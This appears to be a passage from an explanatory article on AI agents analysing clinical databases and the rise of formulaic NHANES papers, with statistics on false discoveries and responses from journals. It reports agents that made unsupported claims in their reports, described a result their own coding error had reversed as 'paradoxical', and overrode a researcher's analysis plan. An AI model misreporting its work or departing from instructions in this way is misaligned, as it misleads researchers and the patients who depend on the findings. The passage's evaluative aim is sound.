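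A hospital's own database is harder because much of what an analyst needs to know isn't written in it. For example, a query that confuses a drug order with a dose a nurse gave will still run. At the Mayo Clinic, Li and colleagues tested an agent on complex synthetic databases. With only a description of the tables, the agent produced the correct patient groups in none of 144 attempts. When the software supplied written local procedures at the step where each applied, the agent succeeded in 137. On 13 real requests from Mayo physicians, which were evidently harder, it found 61% of the tables that human analysts had used, up from 27% without the procedures.

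Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?*, tested whether AI agents could reproduce whole studies. They took 162 published studies of MIMIC-IV, a database of emergency and intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, and hid the numbers in the abstracts. The agents received each study's methods and the database, and had to fill in the results. A run succeeded if it got every qualitative finding right and matched the direction and statistical significance of every effect. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded in 39.9% of tasks.

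The software around the model had a large effect. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 1% of tasks with one agent framework and 31% with another. *FastOMOP* (2026), which reports 84% to 94% accuracy for agents querying three patient databases under rule-based controls, concludes that unreliability comes from the system's architecture and not from the model's ability. This conclusion is too strong, because success also ranged from 6% to 40% across models within a single framework. The models tested are also old, and a newer one reproduced 77% of the claims in SEER-Repro's cancer registry papers.

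*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) examines the errors more closely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on a published dataset of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, which damages central vision. It analysed the data in 18 of the 27 runs and only proposed research questions in the other nine. Six runs in two of the tool's modes made the same mistake at the boundary of an inclusion rule and wrongly excluded the same 184 of 5,978 eyes. When the researchers supplied a plan that left the number of injections out of the statistical model and explained why, most runs included that variable anyway. In four of them, this reduced a hazard ratio of 1.43 to between 1.22 and 1.26.

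Good plans didn't guarantee good code, and one of the best-written plans led to a program that crashed. In another run, a coding error reversed an effect, and the agent reported that better sight at the start was "paradoxically" linked to a shorter period of good sight. Neither the published analysis nor the agents' first attempts accounted for measurements from the same patient being related, much as the test in the hospital ward trial ignored shared wards.

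Agents also overstate what they have found. On 36 tasks using liver cancer records, *ProCARE* reports that 16% of the factual claims in Claude Code's reports and 14% of those in Codex's lacked support in the analysis. The rate was 6% for ProCARE's own system, which must link each claim to a result. *ProCARE* acknowledges that a successful run doesn't establish adequate control of confounding.

That limitation applies to nearly all these tests, because they compare agents with published papers or reference programs. An agent that perfectly reproduces a confounded study also reproduces its error. EmulatRx appears to be the main exception, since its developers compared its estimates with trial results. However, in at least one version, its agents had access to the expected answers.

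### The surge in formulaic papers

NHANES, a US government survey, interviews and examines about 10,000 people every two years, and anyone can download the results. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for NHANES papers that linked a single factor to a single health condition. The search found 25 from 2014 to 2020, 11 in 2021, 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

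Most of these papers follow the same template. The authors choose a factor, such as vitamin C intake, and a condition, such as depression. They adjust for age, sex, smoking and a few other characteristics, then report an odds ratio. Changing the factor or the condition gives another paper. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* describes how a group could put all the survey's variables in a matrix and look for significant pairs without a hypothesis. Most of these conditions have many causes. Because NHANES measures each person once, it often can't show whether the factor or the condition came first.

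Authors also choose which survey years to use. Of 14 papers on an inflammation index calculated from blood counts, ten used only some of the available years. Two of them covered diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had data from 1999 to 2020. There may be innocent reasons, such as a variable missing in some years, but each choice of years is another analysis that someone could run and leave out of the paper.

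Suchak and colleagues then corrected the results of 28 papers on depression for multiple testing, and only 13 remained statistically significant. The common Benjamini–Hochberg correction would have removed none, because all 28 p-values were already below 5%. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli correction that they used is equivalent to assuming that researchers had run about 110 tests. The true number may be even higher, since recent surveys have over 700 variables and nobody knows how many tests went unpublished.

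The evidence that AI caused the surge is indirect. Suchak and colleagues inferred its role from the timing, the repetitive style and the ease of loading NHANES into analysis software, without establishing whether any particular paper used AI. Their counts suggest that something else started the rise, because the number of papers tripled between 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022. Paper mills, which sell manuscripts, and ready-made software packages for NHANES could explain the early growth, and AI may well have sustained it since.

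Later counts show the problem is wider. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identifies 411 NHANES papers that examined the same factor and outcome as another paper, with up to six papers on the same pair. The number of such papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, checked 36 health datasets and flagged nine where publications had risen far above trend and titles had become more formulaic. Papers using those nine datasets rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than forecast.

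Excess papers aren't necessarily bad, and Spick and colleagues did not review them individually. Some of the growth has good causes, such as new data releases. Spick and colleagues also say that outsiders can hardly distinguish paper mills from individuals using language models. MIMIC is among the nine flagged datasets, so some of the published answers in the 162-study test may be wrong.

### Why volume matters

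Suppose researchers test 1,000 associations, of which 50 are real. With 80% power, they find 40 of the real ones. At a 5% significance threshold, they also report about 48 of the 950 that aren't real. Even if every analysis is competent, more than half of the 88 findings are false.

More testing raises the share of false findings if researchers start with the most plausible ideas. If agents tested another 9,000 pairs and 1% were real, they would add 72 true findings and about 446 false ones, so 86% of the new findings would be false. One of the nine datasets is the FDA's collection of voluntary side-effect reports, which can't show how often a side effect occurs or whether the drug caused it. A false alarm based on these reports could also persuade patients to stop taking a drug they need.

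Lowering the threshold to 0.5% would leave about 25 true findings and five false ones from the first 1,000 tests. Testing the 88 original findings on new people with the same power would do better, leaving about 32 true findings and two false ones. Repeating the analysis on the same people doesn't remove false findings, so the redundant papers that did so are poor confirmation. NHANES recruits new participants for each survey, so researchers could find an association in some years and test it in the rest.

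Neither remedy removes confounding. The link between blood cadmium and depression remained after the correction, but smoking raises cadmium levels and smokers are more often depressed. The link could therefore reappear in every survey if smoking is poorly measured.

### What journals and data holders have done

*Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, have said they will reject NHANES papers that don't include further research. If that research uses new participants, this policy is close to the remedy implied by the arithmetic. A complete ban would also exclude good studies.

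The *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (2025) asks authors to explain five aspects of their analysis. *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* expresses doubt that this will work, since AI can write the explanations too. The editors of *PLOS Medicine* have also published advice for authors in *Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets* (Cunha, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2025).

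Most of the changes on the data side still appear to be proposals. Suchak and colleagues want data providers to issue application numbers that papers must cite, as UK Biobank does. Spick and colleagues recommend controlled access together with compulsory preregistration. Their own figures suggest that controlled access alone isn't enough. Researchers need credentials for MIMIC and an institutional licence for TriNetX, a network of hospital records, yet the number of papers using MIMIC rose 2.3-fold and the number using TriNetX rose eightfold. Preregistration would probably do more, since it shows what the researchers planned to test.

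Restricting access also has a drawback. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025) point out in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices* that open data protects against fraud, because other people can check the results.

### Cheaper checking

AI also reduces the work of checking studies. *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data* reports that researchers reproduced 150 published studies using the original databases. Few journals could do that for every submission, but an agent could rerun the analysis in a typical NHANES paper with all the available survey years before an editor sends it to reviewers. It could have done so for the ten papers on the inflammation index that used only some years.

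Agents could also run the whole template at once. The papers Suchak and colleagues reviewed covered 169 factors and 138 conditions, which makes 23,322 possible pairs. If none of the associations were real, about 1,170 would still be significant at the 5% level. With a public table of every result, corrected for the number of tests, readers could see whether a new finding stands out, and there would be little reason to publish one pair at a time. Spick and colleagues similarly suggest treating such simple associations as already available online and therefore unsuitable for publication.

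An agent running these checks can't distinguish the 40 true findings from the 48 false ones by reanalysing data from the same people, or adjust for a confounder that the survey never measured. If the author and the journal use the same model, both may also make the same mistake, as the six runs that lost 184 eyes did. Editors would need to know an agent's error rate before relying on it, because one that fails to reproduce many sound studies would raise too many false alarms. Journals also have to act on what the checks find. Suchak and colleagues cite a study that found journals issued no correction for most papers criticised on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, even when the problem was serious.
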